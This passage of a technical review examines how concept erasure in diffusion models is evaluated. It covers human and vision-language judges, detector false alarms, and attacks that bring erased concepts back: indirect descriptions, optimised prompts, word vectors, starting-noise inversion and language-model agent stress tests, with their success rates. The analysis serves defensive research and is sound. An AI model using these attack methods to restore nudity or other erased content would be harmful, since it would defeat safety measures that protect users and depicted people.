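Trained moderators can apply a written policy on unsafe content more consistently than volunteers, so they are suited to judging whether a model complies with that policy. Consistency doesn't make them better judges of what other people find frightening or degrading, and training may even hide disagreement among users. Chen and colleagues' experts and the volunteers in the PAIR study were therefore not interchangeable, even where both groups assessed nudity.

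### Cost and the welfare of raters

Three judgments on each of 8,015 images make 24,045 judgments, which would take 67 hours for one model at ten seconds each. Doing the same for all 13 erasure methods that Chen and colleagues tested would take about 870 hours, which explains why they used a detector for that part.

People can check a detector's results without labeling every image. Suppose an erased model produces 4,000 images and a detector flags 200. People could label all 200 and a random 400 of the other 3,800. If they found the target in 8 of the 400, that would suggest the detector missed about 76 images in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 33 to 148. This takes 600 labels instead of 4,000, and it measures the detector's errors on the erased model's own images.

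It also exposes people to less harmful material. If the same three experts labelled Chen and colleagues' whole set, each saw about 3,400 images of nudity, violence or horror. The PAIR study admitted only adults, warned them about the images, obtained their consent and collected no identifying information, but it didn't pay them. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* also warned its 20 adult volunteers and obtained their consent. It paid them and let them stop at any time.

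These protections are necessary, but they can affect the results. People who find such images upsetting are more likely to decline or drop out, so those who remain may be more tolerant of them than the public. Blurring the images would make the work less distressing, but it could hide the small details that distinguish a partial failure from a success.

### When a majority label settles the question

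Nearly everyone would give the same label to a clear picture of a cat, so human labels are close to a true standard, and a detector that disagrees with them is almost certainly wrong. People are less likely to agree about horror or harassment. Chen and colleagues left hate out of their annotation because such themes depend heavily on context and often have no distinctive look.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* suggests that agreement between human and automated judges depends on the concept. Volunteers cast 1,662 votes on 400 images, and the researchers compared the majority label with a vision-language judge's label for the 328 images that had at least three votes. The labels matched exactly for 83.7% of the images in the sexual category but only 45.0% of those in the harassment category. The judge may be worse at recognising harassment, or the volunteers may have disagreed about what counts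 as harassment. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations without a figure for agreement between the volunteers.

Small panels make judgments of ambiguous images less reliable. If 95% of people would say that an image shows the target, two independent panels of three will reach different majorities only about 1% of the time. If 60% would say so, the panels will disagree 46% of the time, and even a perfect detector would often seem wrong when compared with a single panel.

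For contested concepts, reporting the share of raters who saw the target in each image is better than reporting a majority vote. If erasure reduces this share from 60% to 40% for one image and from 100% to 60% for another, a majority vote counts the first as a complete success and the second as a complete failure. Yet the share fell twice as much for the second image.

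## Multimodal language models as judges

To avoid the cost of human labels, many researchers use a vision-language judge, a multimodal language model that takes images and text as input. The judge receives a generated image and written instructions, and sometimes the original prompt or pictures of the target. It returns a short answer in a fixed format, and a program counts the answers. LlavaGuard is a specialised judge, but general-purpose judges can check for almost any target because testers only have to change the instructions.

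### What the judge is asked

George and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, whether each image contains a given concept. They use 20 prompts per concept and eight images per prompt, or about 10,000 images for each erased model. "No" counts as a success for the target concept and as a failure for concepts the erased model should keep. The results for MACE show why both checks are necessary. After it had erased artistic styles, the judge detected the target style in practically none of the images, but it detected unrelated concepts in only 1% of the images that should have shown them.

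Grebe and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, to recognise celebrities and cartoon characters in 100 images per test. They first checked that it recognised the targets in over 99% of the base model's images. After the EraseFlow method erased Angela Merkel, Gemini recognised her in none of the images, but it recognised three other politicians in only 16.7% of their images on average.

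*MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) erases several concepts from the same scene. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the prompt, the erased model's image and three reference pictures of a target, and answers "present" or "absent". Ko, Kim and Lee describe this protocol as similar to that of the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark by Moon and colleagues. The instructions tell the judge to answer "absent" if the target is ambiguous or only partly visible, so a Mario half hidden behind a tree could count as erased. The same rule applies to the other things in the prompt, for which "absent" counts as damage. Unclear images therefore raise the erasure score and lower the retention score.

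A judge can also compare methods directly. In tests of the PAIR method, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* used GPT-5.2 to rank four shuffled candidates. Like the paper's human preference study, this ranking doesn't measure how often erasure succeeds.

### The case against a fixed list of classes

George and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on ordinary classifiers alone. First, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot detect Pikachu, Brad Pitt or Monet's style. Second, the style classifier released with UnlearnCanvas was trained on that dataset's own version of each style. The dataset's "Van Gogh" images differ from his paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, so the classifier often fails on images that imitate the real paintings. Third, classifiers trained on photographs do worse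 on generated images.

The first point is clearly right, and *D-Scope* supports the second, reporting under 10% accuracy for the UnlearnCanvas classifier. The evidence for the third is mixed. Liu and colleagues' audit of ResNet-50 supports it for parachutes but not for churches, and their retrained classifier did well on both. The argument is therefore strongest against classifiers that researchers use without retraining or checking them.

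A vision-language judge may be inaccurate. George and colleagues found that Qwen's answers matched manual inspection much better than the classifiers' labels did, but they give no agreement figures, and the generated images in this check came from unmodified Stable Diffusion. The source of the images matters because ShareGPT4V, another vision-language model, went from best to worst of three systems in Wei and colleagues' test once the images came from erased models.

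### Four labels instead of two

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* has Qwen3-VL-8B apply the same four labels as its human raters. For nudity they are:

- **Not relevant:** the image shows no human figure.
- **Safe:** it shows a fully covered person.
- **Partial:** it shows some exposure, such as a swimsuit or visible underwear.
- **Full:** it shows clear and explicit nudity.

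Seven other rubrics define the same labels for themes such as violence, hate and self-harm. The safety rate is the share of all images labelled safe or partial, so images of noise or empty rooms lower a model's score.

The table shows the effect on images from 79 adversarial prompts in the Ring-A-Bell set. EBSG is the paper's own method.

| Model | Flagged by NudeNet | Full | Safe or partial | Not relevant |
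|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.3% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 3.8% |
| ESD | 35.4% | 13.9% | 78.5% | 7.6% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 96.2% | 1.3% |

RECE has an erasure rate of 91% as measured by NudeNet, but nearly half of its images contain no person. The judge also found no full nudity in RECE's images, so the low safety rate is due to missing people rather than remaining nudity. Someone who only wants to block explicit images could still reasonably choose RECE over ESD.

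An image labeled "Not relevant" can still be intact. In a separate test that added noise during generation, the researchers inspected every EBSG image with this label, and all were coherent pictures that had drifted away from the requested scene. The rubric doesn't include the prompt, so an image can also count as safe without matching the request, such as a portrait of a dressed woman when the prompt asked for two men on a beach.

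The "not relevant" label is harder to justify for themes without an obvious subject. On prompts about self-harm, EBSG reduced full violations in Stable Diffusion 3 from 46.7% to 5.0%, while images labelled not relevant rose from 23.3% to 48.3%. A picture of an empty garden would get no credit under this labelling, although it may be a good response to such a prompt.

### Counting partial violations as successes

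The safety rate measures how often a model avoids full violations, so a method that changes every nude figure into one in underwear would score 100% without producing any clean images. Under the nudity rubric, the judge must also choose the milder label when in doubt, so a topless picture could count as a success.

This leniency also raises the base model's score. On another set of 142 adversarial prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion had a safety rate of 64.1%, although NudeNet flagged 64.8% of the same images. So at least 29% of the images were flagged by NudeNet but labelled safe or partial by the judge. Some of these were probably false alarms, and others may have shown real but limited nudity.

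### How well the labels matched people's

The main text of *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* reports that the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 82.6% of 328 images. That figure treats safe and partial as one label. With all four labels separate, agreement was 62.2%. The paper's precision and recall figures are enough to work out the full comparison:

| Human majority | Judge: safe or partial | Judge: full | Judge: not relevant |
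|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial (211) | 160 | 51 | 0 |
| Full (34) | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Not relevant (83) | 2 | 2 | 79 |

The judge recognised irrelevant images very well and missed only two of the 34 full violations. But it raised false alarms too often, and people disagreed with 53 of the 85 "full violation" labels it gave. Its labels would give a safety rate of 50% on this set, compared with 64% for the human labels.

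Even if an overly strict judge makes the published safety rates conservative, it would exaggerate the improvement from erasure if most of its false alarms were on the base model's images. The base model, EBSG and a rival method called SAFREE each produced a third of the images, but the paper doesn't report agreement for each one, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Counting only "safe" images as successes would not solve the problem of partial violations. Of the 160 images that both the judge and the raters labeled either safe or partial, they gave the same label to only 93 (58%). The raters' shortened rubric may explain some of the disagreement.

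Agreement on nudity was much better, with 40 of 43 images matching after the merger. With so few images, though, the 95% interval is wide, from 81% to 98.5%.

### Wording and position

Small differences in the instructions can change which images count as failures. Under the nudity rubric, the judge labels stylised figures without clear anatomy as safe unless they are explicit, while the violence rubric forbids giving a milder label because of style. Erasure often distorts bodies, so the nudity rubric may count nudity as erased when it has only become blurry. Under Ko and colleagues' rule, a partly visible target counts as absent, but a judge asked simply whether the image contains the target could well answer "yes". Erasure rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable even if both used the same judge.

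In rankings, a judge may favour a candidate because of its position. Shuffling stops this from consistently helping one method, but it also hides real differences. If position alone decides a share *b* of first places among four candidates, a method that deserves a share *s* will receive

$$s_{\text{measured}} = (1-b)\,s + \frac{b}{4}$$

With *s* at 60% and *b* at 30%, the measured share is 49.5%.

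Position is most likely to matter when the judge sees little difference between the images, which may happen often. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 672 pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for judges of generated images. The judge scored each image's safety from 1 to 10. When the scores differed, it picked the safer image 94.7% of the time, but it was right on only 41.8% of all pairs, which implies that about 56% were ties. If a judge has to rank images without ties, position could decide many such cases.

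### Refusals

Commercial models may refuse to assess explicit images, especially the most explicit ones. Suppose 80 of the base model's 100 images show nudity, and the judge flags 40 of them but refuses to assess the other 40. After erasure, 30 of 100 images show milder nudity, and the judge flags them all. The true reduction is 62.5%, but the measured reduction is only 25% if refusals count as clean and 55% if testers exclude them.

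Counting refusals as nudity gives the right answer in this example, but it would overcount nudity if the judge also refused harmless images. Testers should report refusals separately for each model and have people label the refused images. Grebe and colleagues avoid the problem by using NudeNet and Q16 for nudity and gore, and Gemini only for people and characters. A judge that runs on the testers' own computers avoids a provider's filters, but it may still refuse because of its training.

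### Unfamiliar artists and people

A multimodal language model used as a judge has no fixed list of classes, but it can recognise only what it learned in training or what the testers show it. Einstein and Merkel are easy to recognise, but a little-known illustrator or a private person is much harder. A judge that can't recognise them may answer "no" to every image, which produces a perfect erasure rate even if the concept was not erased. Some commercial models also decline to name real people from their faces.

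Running the judge on the base model's images first, as Grebe and colleagues did, exposes a judge that can't recognize the target, provided the generator can draw it. A poor result on the base model's images is harder to interpret. The judge used by Moon and colleagues did not find the requested style in 36.2% of the base model's images, and either the generator or the judge could have been at fault. Testing the judge on the artist's real works as well would show whether it can recognize the style.

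Reference pictures help the judge recognize unfamiliar targets, but it may rely on incidental features that the pictures share. If all three show a character in a red cap, the judge may miss the character without it. It is also difficult to distinguish a target from closely related concepts. When Ko and colleagues erased single concepts, the success rate was 100% for Luigi but 16.3% for wolves. The model may still have drawn wolves in most of the images, but the judge may also have mistaken husky-like dogs for wolves. Human labels on those images would help distinguish the two explanations.

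### New versions and related models

A newer version of a judge isn't necessarily better. In the MJ-Bench results, LLaVA-1.5-13b picked the safer image in 60.7% of the pairs it didn't rate as ties, while LLaVA-1.6-vicuna-13b did so in 45.6%, which is worse than guessing. Changing the judge can therefore change an erasure rate even if the images stay the same. Testers can store an open model and reuse it, but the provider of a commercial model can update or withdraw it.

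Another risk arises when related models help to build a method and then grade it. Ko and colleagues used a Qwen language model to write the test prompts and supply lists of unrelated concepts for training. A Qwen vision model then approved prompts whose targets it recognised in the base model's images, and another graded the results. Targets that Qwen models recognise poorly would tend to drop out of the benchmark before grading. But the judge did not directly train the erasure method, and 13 human participants also gave the method the highest scores for removal. The risk would be greater if a method learned from the judge's own answers, as it is when testers use one detector for both training and grading.

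A rubric can favour a method even when the method and the judge do not share a model. EBSG steers nude figures towards clothed people, and its rubric gives credit only when a person remains. Keeping the person is a sensible goal when erasing nudity, but the rubric puts methods designed to remove the whole figure at a disadvantage.

### What the remedies cost

Some remedies take very little effort. Testers can publish the exact instructions, the model version and the count for every label, including refusals, and save the images so that others can grade them again. Always taking the judge's most probable answer, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* does, makes results easier to repeat, but it also repeats any bias the judge has.

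Testing for bias takes more computing. Using three wordings of each question and two unrelated judges would increase the number of answers per erased model from 10,000 to 60,000, though a random sample of 500 images would need only 3,000. When a judge ranks four candidates, putting each one in every position once takes four rankings instead of one.

Human labels take the most work of these remedies and are the most informative. In the comparison above, the judge labelled 18% of the images without a full violation as full violations. Measuring a rate of that size to within five percentage points takes about 230 such images. If three raters spend ten seconds on each image, the labelling takes about two hours of work for one erased model, or 25 hours for 13. Fiedler found that a shared correction can make comparisons worse than the raw scores, so testers can't save this time by measuring the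 judge's errors on one model and applying them to the rest.

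## Indirect and adversarial prompts

Even a perfect judge can assess only the images the model generates from the test prompts. If every prompt names the target concept, the test measures only how the model responds to that name.

Most erasure methods also start from the concept's name. UCE, for example, edits only the cross-attention weights, which in tests by Wei and colleagues made up 19.2 million of the model's 1.07 billion parameters. It doesn't change the layers that turn noise into an image. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) examined seven methods and suggested that all of them work as a kind of input filter, blocking the inputs their developers thought of but leaving most of the model's ability to draw the concept in place.

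### Descriptions that avoid the name

Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten synonyms or nicknames, five short descriptions and five long ones for each of 79 objects. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk. They generated 30 images per prompt. The table shows relative erasure, calculated from their erasure rates, because the base model also draws the object less often when the prompt doesn't name it.

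| Prompts | Object found in base model's images | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 89.1% | 81.5% | 98.5% |
| Synonyms | 59.1% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% |
| Short descriptions | 70.7% | 54.2% | 68.9% | 66.6% |
| Long descriptions | 76.8% | 50.1% | 65.9% | 61.6% |

MACE's erasure rate falls from 98.6% to 70.5%, and the correction makes this fall even steeper, because the base model already leaves the object out of 5.7% of images generated from names and 23.2% of those generated from long descriptions.

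The ranking also changes, with MACE beating UCE by 17 percentage points when the prompt names the object but trailing it by 4 points on long descriptions. The 4-point gap may be due to chance, since there are only 395 long descriptions. All these figures are also approximate because the detector makes errors on images from erased models. But neither the small sample nor the detector's errors is likely to explain MACE's drop of 37 points.

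A description might be too vague to identify the target. To check this, four native English speakers read 94 of the descriptions and picked the matching concept from five options. They were right every time for objects and 93% of the time for celebrities.

Unlike those readers, the base model rarely identified a celebrity from a description. Its erasure rate on short descriptions is 96.0% before any concept is erased, so a method has almost no room to improve. MACE scores 97.9%, and Concept Ablation scores 90.7%, which is worse than no erasure. A high score would be evidence of erasure only if the generator could recognise people from descriptions beforehand.

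For unsafe content, MACE's relative erasure falls from 65% when prompts use the category's name to 12% when they use long descriptions. This result needs more caution because Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep the descriptions indirect and fully safe, so some of the flagged images may be harmless. Erasure would not remove these false alarms, so they would make every method look weak.

### What an attack success rate counts

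The attack success rate is the share of attempts that bring the concept back, but papers differ on whether an attempt is one image, one prompt, or a strategy that produces several images.

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* reports two success rates. The image-level rate is the share of all images that show the target. The hypothesis-level rate is the share of strategies that produce the target in at least one of ten images. The second rate can be much higher because each strategy gets ten chances to succeed.

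*VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, uses another definition of success for some attacks. It counts a case as a success if the target appears in the output from either the attack or the ordinary prompt, so the attack's success rate includes erasure failures that needed no attack. The paper's percentages also imply that the number of cases varies between methods, which would mean that the methods were not all given the same test. In its NudeNet results for UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches over prompts, ESD's 76.1% fits 142 cases but not 118, while VisualErase's 30.5% is 36 of 118.

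Access matters as much as the denominator, and the access needed to find an input can differ from the access needed to use it.

| What the tester searches | Needed to find the input | Needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, by trial and error | A prompt box | A prompt box |
| Words, by optimisation | Often a model's weights | A prompt box |
| An artificial word vector | Weights and example pictures | A way to load custom vectors |
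| The starting noise | Weights and a picture of the target | A way to set the starting noise |

Pham and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who has the erased model's weights, knows which method erased the concept, and has example pictures and considerable computing power, but cannot change the weights. An attacker who could change them could retrain the model on the pictures.

### Optimised words and word vectors

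Lu and colleagues compared direct prompts with input searches across seven methods. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, and the last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts. One version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, and the other changes the wider denoiser. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to produce more of the target, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial inputs during erasure and trains against them.

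| Method | Direct prompts | Prompt search | Optimised word vector | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, wider | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

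On direct prompts, the results for all seven methods are within 4.4 percentage points of one another. With an optimised word vector, they range from 0.6% to 71.2%. Testers need to search for both prompts and vectors, as the results for RECE show. It resisted the prompt search nearly as well as gradient ascent did, but the optimised word vector brought the object back in more than half of the images.

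Like gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO resisted the word vector but lost many unrelated concepts, so some of their robustness may come from general damage to the model.

Failing to find an input that brings a concept back is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Textual inversion has more freedom than a search over words because it can use vectors that match no real word. Yet on models erased with gradient ascent or Task Vector, it recovered the object less often than the prompt search did. It therefore missed concepts that could still be reached, so each recovery rate is better read as a minimum.

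Pham and colleagues introduced this use of textual inversion. Their optimised vectors raised average recognition across seven erasure methods from 9.9% to 57.9% for erased objects and from 8.2% to 67.1% for erased celebrities. They concluded that an attacker could fully circumvent all seven, but their results are less uniform. After FMN had erased single objects, the vectors brought back the parachute in 93.4% of images but the church and the English springer in none of 500.

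The nudity result needs a better baseline. Across 4,703 images, the attack raised the erased models' average number of exposed body parts from 26 to 171, while the unmodified model produced 100. The erased models exceeded the unmodified model because the attack added a vector for nudity to every I2P prompt, not because they had become better at drawing nudity. Most of those prompts don't ask for nudity on their own, so a fair comparison would give the unmodified model an equally explicit request.

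### Word vectors and starting noise with less access

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested how much these results depend on access to the erased model. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplane and cat, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to check the generated images for the erased category. In some tests they ran the search on the erased model itself, and in others they ran it on the unmodified model, which anyone can download, and gave the result to the erased model.

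Another test used inversion, which works backwards from an existing picture to a starting noise that would produce it. Image-editing tools use the same technique. The figures below for starting noise come from tests with an empty prompt.

| Input | Model used for the search | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
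| Word vector | Base | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Word vector | Erased | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise | Base | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise | Erased | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The base model scored 96.1% on direct prompts. When the attacker had no access to the erased model, the word vector's success rate fell by half or more for every method. Reporting only the fourth row would therefore greatly overstate what such an attacker can do with a word vector. A variant of the search on the base model raised that attacker's success rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but barely changed it for Receler.

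Receler trains against adversarial prompts, and these recovered the erased concept no more often than direct prompts did. That training did not protect against a chosen starting noise. A plausible explanation for UCE's 95.2% is that UCE changes how the model responds to words. An empty prompt contains none, so the erased model behaves almost like the original.

### Stress tests by language-model agents

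Fixed prompt sets can become less useful as developers learn to pass them. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* instead uses several language models to design new tests. One agent proposes a strategy and a second criticises it, drawing on summaries of published research. A third writes and runs the code. NudeNet or a vision-language judge checks the images, and a summary of the outcome is fed into the next round.

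The researchers ran ten rounds of ten images for each of ten concepts that ESD had erased. With the agents, the target appeared in 51.1% of the images, compared with 12.6% when GPT-5 just wrote adversarial prompts. The next-best method was Ring-A-Bell, an automated prompt search. The paper gives Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but its ten results in the same table average 48.9%. Using 48.9% reduces the agents' lead to 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 images per method.

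The agents' advantage is clearer on concepts that other tests rarely recovered. They produced Mickey Mouse in 20% of images and Superman in 17%, while Ring-A-Bell produced them in 1% and 2%, respectively. Ring-A-Bell did better on nudity and violence, with 84% and 54% against the agents' 67% and 20%. A tester who used only one of these methods would miss different failures depending on which one they chose.

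The comparison between erasure methods depends partly on how reliably the agents' code runs. Against UCE, 57% of the agents' strategies produced at least one image showing the target, compared with 34% against MACE. But all of the strategies for UCE ran successfully, and only 73% of those for MACE did. If crashed strategies count as failures to find the target, as the paper's formula implies, the rate for MACE among strategies that ran is about 47%, and crashes account for more than half of the gap between the two methods.

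### False alarms in attack results

Detector errors also affect attack success rates, as Xiang and colleagues found for nudity. After erasure with VisualErase, NudeNet counted 36 of 118 UnlearnDiffAtk cases as successes, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. NudeNet had flagged things such as male torsos, blurred patches, armour and puppets.

The stricter check combines LlavaGuard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence. It doesn't count bare skin, underwear or heavily blurred anatomy. The table shows how much the choice of check changes the results of this one attack.

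| Model | NudeNet | Recognisable anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| RECE | 63.4% | 2.1% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% |

The stricter check also removes most of the base model's successes on direct prompts, finding nudity in 35.6% of cases where NudeNet found it in 94.1%. Either NudeNet raises many false alarms on these images too, or the stricter check misses a lot of real nudity. Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds on 83 labelled images, where it made no false alarms and caught 15 of 19 positives. With so few positives, its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The result of 0 in 118 is therefore good evidence that recognisable nudity was rare, but it can't show that there was none.

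The stricter check comes from the same researchers as VisualErase, which trails STEREO and AdvUnlearn under NudeNet but ties for first under the new check. The check applies the same thresholds to every model, without information about which model produced an image. But VisualErase sometimes blurs anatomy instead of clothing it, and the rule counts a strong blur as a success, though someone who wanted a normal picture of a dressed person might not.

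False alarms affect other targets as well. After VisualErase removed Taylor Swift, the face detector gave attack success rates of 4%, 4% and 8% for three prompt searches. Xiang and colleagues checked all eight images counted as successes and found no recognisable likeness of her. They gave up measuring a rate for the tench because the classifier often labelled fishing scenes and other fish as tench.

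False positives inflate the success rate more when an attack is scored on the best of several images. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images and a strategy succeeds when any of its ten images is flagged, about 40% of strategies will be counted as successful against a model that never draws the target. Successful attacks are usually few enough to check by hand. One person could check 36 flagged cases in a few minutes, and papers could report the confirmed count beside the automatic one.

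### Does the search find the concept or supply it?

Even a genuine picture of the target doesn't prove that the erased model had kept the concept, because an optimised input can itself carry information about the target. Textual inversion, which optimises a word vector, was originally designed to give a model a concept from the user's pictures without changing its weights. Starting noise can carry far more information than a word vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it consists of 16,384 numbers, compared with 768 for a word vector, and is the same size as the compressed picture the model produces.

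*TINA* (2026) proposed a test that searches for a starting noise and uses no text. It described a successful reconstruction as "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. A few months later, the same group reported a control in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that undermines this claim. An unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialised model reproduce the target. That model had not been trained on any images, so everything recognisable must have come from the search.

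TINA+ therefore penalises paths from noise to image whose latents have far less energy than in ordinary generation. With this constraint, the test still recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases after erasure with STEREO, although the six searches over prompts and word vectors had recovered her in none. This is better evidence that something remained, but a random network is an easy control to pass. A model that has learned to draw faces but was not trained on hers would be a harder control, because the noise might then need to supply only the details specific to her face.

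Pham and colleagues came closer to that control for word vectors. They trained two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second generator's training data. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit, and also for concepts that Stable Diffusion had probably never seen. With their vectors, the erased models also placed erased concepts in new scenes about as well as the original model did. That would be difficult with a vector that only copied the example pictures. These results support the view that most of the seven methods had left much of the concept in place. But the success rate doesn't measure how much was left, because a vector may partly reproduce a concept that the model never learned.

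The rate also depends on how well the search works. When Xiang and colleagues ran an optimised-vector attack for nudity in their tests of VisualErase, the stricter check found nudity in 3.5% of the base model's cases and 49.3% of AdvUnlearn's. The base model can draw nudity, so the difference can't reflect stored knowledge. A tester couldn't tell this from AdvUnlearn's figure alone.

Plain descriptions avoid most of these difficulties. A sentence about a loyal companion with a wagging tail contains no picture of a dog, so if an erased model generates a dog from it, the dog's appearance must have come from the model's weights.

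### Which users each test represents

Direct prompts represent a user who names the target, and descriptions represent a user who avoids the name or doesn't think to use it. These tests matter most for a public service where users can only enter text prompts. Agent tests more closely resemble a persistent user who learns from failed attempts, although the agents can also run code on the model, which users of such a service cannot do.

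Optimised prompts matter for a public service even when finding them requires the model's weights, because one person with access can find a prompt and everyone else can copy the text. Word vectors and starting noise spread less easily, because the service would have to accept them as inputs. Services that let people upload pictures for editing are an exception, and the inversion results in *M-ErasureBench* reflect a realistic use of them. However, anyone who starts from a picture of the target already has that picture, so the extra harm comes mainly from the new versions they can make of it.

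People who run the model on their own computers normally have access to its weights. But anyone who can load a word vector into an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also download the unmodified version, so resistance to the attack protects very little. Resistance matters much more when a developer releases only the erased model and keeps the base model private.

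## Tests inside the model and the cost of relearning

Searches for inputs that bring back an erased concept can miss a concept that remains in the model, and the inputs themselves can supply part of it. Some researchers therefore give the model part of an image, disturb its sampling, or train it further, then measure how easily the concept returns.

### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance from removal, and the two lead to different predictions. If erasing "church" only steers the model away from churches, the model should still draw one when given a hint other than the prompt, such as a half-finished picture. Such hints should also fail if erasure has made churches improbable. Removal should also damage similar concepts more, because making churches improbable may affect other old buildings.

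The two mechanisms should also produce different replacements. Under avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the image towards any particular subject, so the model should draw many different things. Under removal, the prompt still guides the image towards a church, and the model should consistently draw the closest thing it can. When Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened each erasure, gradient ascent and Task Vector often converged on one replacement, while the two versions of ESD produced varied images.

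Consistent replacements are only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a method that redirects "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" would also produce them, even if it left everything the model had learned about Grumpy Cat in place. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce this pattern.

The table shows their other three tests. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100, and the other figures are the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target.

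| Model | Masked image filled in | CLIP score inside the mask | Finished after 5 base steps | Finished after 10 base steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.7% | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD, wider | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
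| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

### Filling in a masked image

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the target and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the images across the seven methods, compared with 78% for the base model. This seems to show that none of the methods removed much.

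A simpler explanation is that the classifier recognised the unchanged part of the picture. The square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, leaving about 81% of the original. This would also explain why the classifier still recognised the target in more than 60% of the images from STEREO and gradient ascent, although Lu and colleagues write that these methods filled in little or nothing meaningful. Running the classifier on pictures with a plain grey square would show how much the surroundings contribute.

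The CLIP scores are more useful because they measure only the square. They suggest that STEREO restored the least and UCE the most, but no fixed CLIP score shows that a concept is absent. A model may also fill the square convincingly by copying from its surroundings. Task Vector, for example, filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, but a model never trained on Van Gogh's paintings might also continue swirls that reach the edge of the square. Covering the whole object and leaving only its usual setting would better test whether the model retains the concept.

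### Finishing an image the base model began

In the completion test, when the base model ran the first ten of the 50 steps, the target appeared in 62.1% of UCE's images, 21.2% of STEREO's and 3.2% of gradient ascent's. The methods differ far more on this test than on inpainting.

Some methods that had resisted a search over prompts did poorly on completion. For RECE, the search recovered the target in 7.2% of images, while completion recovered it in 45.4%. STEREO's completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the base model ran ten steps instead of five, so a completion rate means little without the number of steps.

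The model erased with gradient ascent finished only 3.2% of the images recognisably, so a partial image doesn't guarantee a recognisable result. But gradient ascent pushes a model away from the target, so this model may break up a shape that a neutral one would have finished. A generator trained without the target would be a fairer control. If it finished 40% of the images recognisably, RECE's 45.4% would be weak evidence of remaining knowledge.

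### Adding noise during sampling

The third test uses neither a search nor a picture. After each denoising step, Lu and colleagues add random noise to the latent, so that the image can wander off the path that the erased model would normally take:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

Here *ε* is fresh random noise and *η* sets its strength. If the erasure only blocks the usual path to the target, some of these altered paths should still reach it.

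With ordinary prompts and no added noise, the wider version of ESD produced the target in 1.0% of images. The noise test raised this to 27.7%, but it also allowed more attempts per prompt. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. If each image independently had a 1% chance of showing the target, at least one of the 24 would show it for 21% of prompts.

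Standard samplers with some randomness also brought erased concepts back. One of them produced the target in 18.3% of UCE's images, so the extra noise added less than four percentage points. For the wider version of ESD, the rate doubled from 13.8% to 27.7%. Comparing the best of 24 noisy images with the best of 24 ordinary ones would separate the effect of noise from the effect of repeated attempts.

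### The least-action barrier

Zhu proposes a measure that adds the smallest push to the sampling process that makes the concept appear, instead of adding random noise. Needing a larger push should mean that the method removed the concept more thoroughly.

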